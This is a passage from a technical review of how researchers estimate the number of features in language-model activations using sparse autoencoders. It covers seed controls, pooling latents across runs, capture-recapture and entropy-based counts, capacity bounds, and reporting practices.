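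The SAEs also differ in sparsity, because k rose with the width. Peng and colleagues checked the effect by retraining the SAEs at these three widths with k = 128. The Gemini numbers fell to 221, 2,405 and 12,893, but they still grow at about the same rate, so the changes in k do not explain the growth.

A second control shows how much of the disagreement comes from the random seed. When the researchers retrained the Gemini SAEs with a different seed, 91.8% of latents at width 512 had a match in the new SAE of the same width, compared with 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. At this last width, 17,856 latents matched across seeds and 15,881 matched in both larger SAEs. Most of the latents that failed the persistence test could therefore have failed because of the seed rather than the width, so a drop in agreement at 32,768 would not show that N is near that width.

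These results come from embedding models, whereas a generative language model has activations at every position and layer and uses them to predict the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest studying the residual stream next. The results from GPT-2 and Gemma make it likely that reproducible latents keep growing in number there too, at least up to 65,536, but those experiments compared seeds, not widths.

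### Pooling the latents from many runs

A single SAE may miss features that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose found that many latents with no match in another run had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. This suggests collecting the distinct latents from many SAEs and checking whether the collection stops growing.

Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch some more. If 42% of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about 42% of the population. Applying this method to the two Pythia-160M SAEs gives 32,768 / 0.42, or about 78,000 features.

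The calculation assumes that every feature is equally easy to find, but Paulo and Belrose's larger experiment, which trained nine SAEs, shows that this is far from true. If each feature had a 42% chance of appearing in any run, only about 1% of an SAE's latents would be missing from all eight others (0.58⁸ = 0.013). The actual figure was about 35%. Some features must be very easy to find and others very hard, which makes the estimate too low.

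We can also count the pool directly. If 35% of the latents in each of nine SAEs are unique, they total about 103,000. The remaining 65% add at least 21,000 distinct latents, for a total of at least 124,000. This total would keep growing with more runs. The share of unique latents fell only slowly as Paulo and Belrose added SAEs. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which implies that some latents would have no counterpart however many SAEs were added.

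Gerasimov and colleagues built such a pool from their GPT-2 SAEs. They went through the latents one by one, adding each only if its cosine similarity with every latent already in the pool was below 0.7. About 8% of the 16,384 latents in each SAE matched latents in at most four of the other 95. These latents alone suggest a pool of at least 25,000 directions, and up to 126,000 if each is unique to its SAE.

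But the pool can grow larger than the number of features in the network. In the researchers' synthetic test, 80 planted features pointed in unrelated directions in 32 dimensions, and another 20 all lay in one plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time because each run divided the plane differently. Pooling many runs would therefore produce far more than 20 directions for those features.

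The unstable latents also contribute less to the network's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents from GPT-2's reconstructed activations harmed next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more of the unstable latents because those are less active.

The researchers selected the 16,384 most reproducible directions in the pool and used them to initialize a new SAE. In one such selection, every direction had appeared in at least about 30% of the runs. After brief training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. So a single SAE can have room for 16,384 fairly reproducible directions and still learn only about half that many highly stable ones. Training, as well as the network, limits how many stable directions an SAE learns.

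### Effective counts and capacity

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* measures how widely a network spreads its activity over an SAE's latents. Let pᵢ be latent i's share of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The negated sum is the Shannon entropy of the shares. If 100 latents are equally active, F is 100. If one of two latents accounts for 90% of the activation, F is 1.4. Dead latents don't contribute and rarely active ones contribute little, so the number of inputs the researcher checks affects F much less than it affects a count of live latents.

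F is much smaller than N when some features are far more common than others. Suppose an SAE has learned all the features perfectly, and the share of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i. F is then about 180 for 1,000 features and about 740 for 10,000. The paper interprets F as the number of neurons the network would need to carry the same information without interference, rather than as a literal count of features.

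Feature splitting also affects F. If every latent splits into two equally active ones, F doubles. F is therefore most useful for comparing layers or networks using SAEs of the same type, width and sparsity, where such effects may be similar.

Capacity bounds, which don't require SAEs, limit how many features could fit into d dimensions. Peng and colleagues take their formal version of the linear representation hypothesis from *How many features can a language model store under the linear representation hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026). This version requires that the activation be a sum of feature directions and that it determine the feature strengths. For a fixed number of active features, random directions meet this requirement with high probability if d is at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of features. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially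 with d.

A rough calculation shows how generous this is. The chance that two random directions have a cosine above ε is at most about exp(−dε²/2). With N directions there are about N²/2 pairs, so we can expect to find N directions without any such pair as long as N is below about

exp(dε²/4)

For d = 256, this gives about 300 directions if no cosine may exceed 0.3, 28,000 if the limit is 0.4, and 9 million if it is 0.5. Conjecture's 100,000 features would fit with a limit of about 0.42. For d = 4,096, a limit of 0.2 allows more than 10¹⁷ directions. The result depends so heavily on the chosen limit that it is almost no help in estimating how many features a network actually has.

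Reading features back out is harder than fitting them in. Suppose a network stores 100,000 features as random directions in 256 dimensions, with five active at strength 1. We detect the active ones by taking the dot product of the activation vector with each feature's direction and keeping those above 0.5. The interference has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so an inactive feature passes the threshold with a probability of about 0.00017. That gives about 17 false alarms per input, compared with five real features. With 512 features, fewer than one input in ten would have a false alarm. A network that reads features in this simple way could use far fewer of them than the geometry allows, though a more complicated method could do better.

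### What to report with an estimate

Researchers who estimate the number of features in a language model should report the layer, the kind of activation and the text, since all three can change the estimate. They should also report the type of SAE and, for each width, the L0, the number of training tokens and the share of dead latents. They should test more than one value of k. In the Pythia-70m results, a researcher who had tried only k = 256 would have reported a few hundred reproducible latents, while k = 64 gives thousands.

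A report should state the matching rule alongside the estimate, because the number of matches depends on it. Peng and colleagues compared the 131,072-wide SAEs from their two embedding models by the correlation between latents' activations. About 11,000 latents matched at a threshold of 0.7 and 27,000 at 0.5. A report should therefore give the count at several thresholds, and the number of comparisons should be the same for every width.

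Three controls would make the number much easier to interpret:

- **Another seed at every width.** Agreement between widths means little where SAEs of the same width agree no better.
- **A longer run at the largest width.** If doubling the training tokens changes the count, the SAEs are undertrained.
- **The same network with random weights.** Directions that recur there cannot reflect anything the network learned.

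The report should also say how close the same series came to the known N on planted data.

If the count has levelled off, the report should give a range at least as wide as the gap between neighbouring widths, as in the 2023 estimate of 512 to 1,024. If the count is still growing at the largest width, the series does not give an estimate of N, and the report should give the number of reproducible directions instead. For layer 7 of GPT-2, the report might read: "In TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents and k = 64, about 28,000 directions recur with a cosine of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of runs with other seeds. This number nearly doubled with each doubling of the width, so we cannot estimate the total." The report should not add that the layer has at least 28,000 features, because some of the recurring directions may be merged latents or pieces of a curve.
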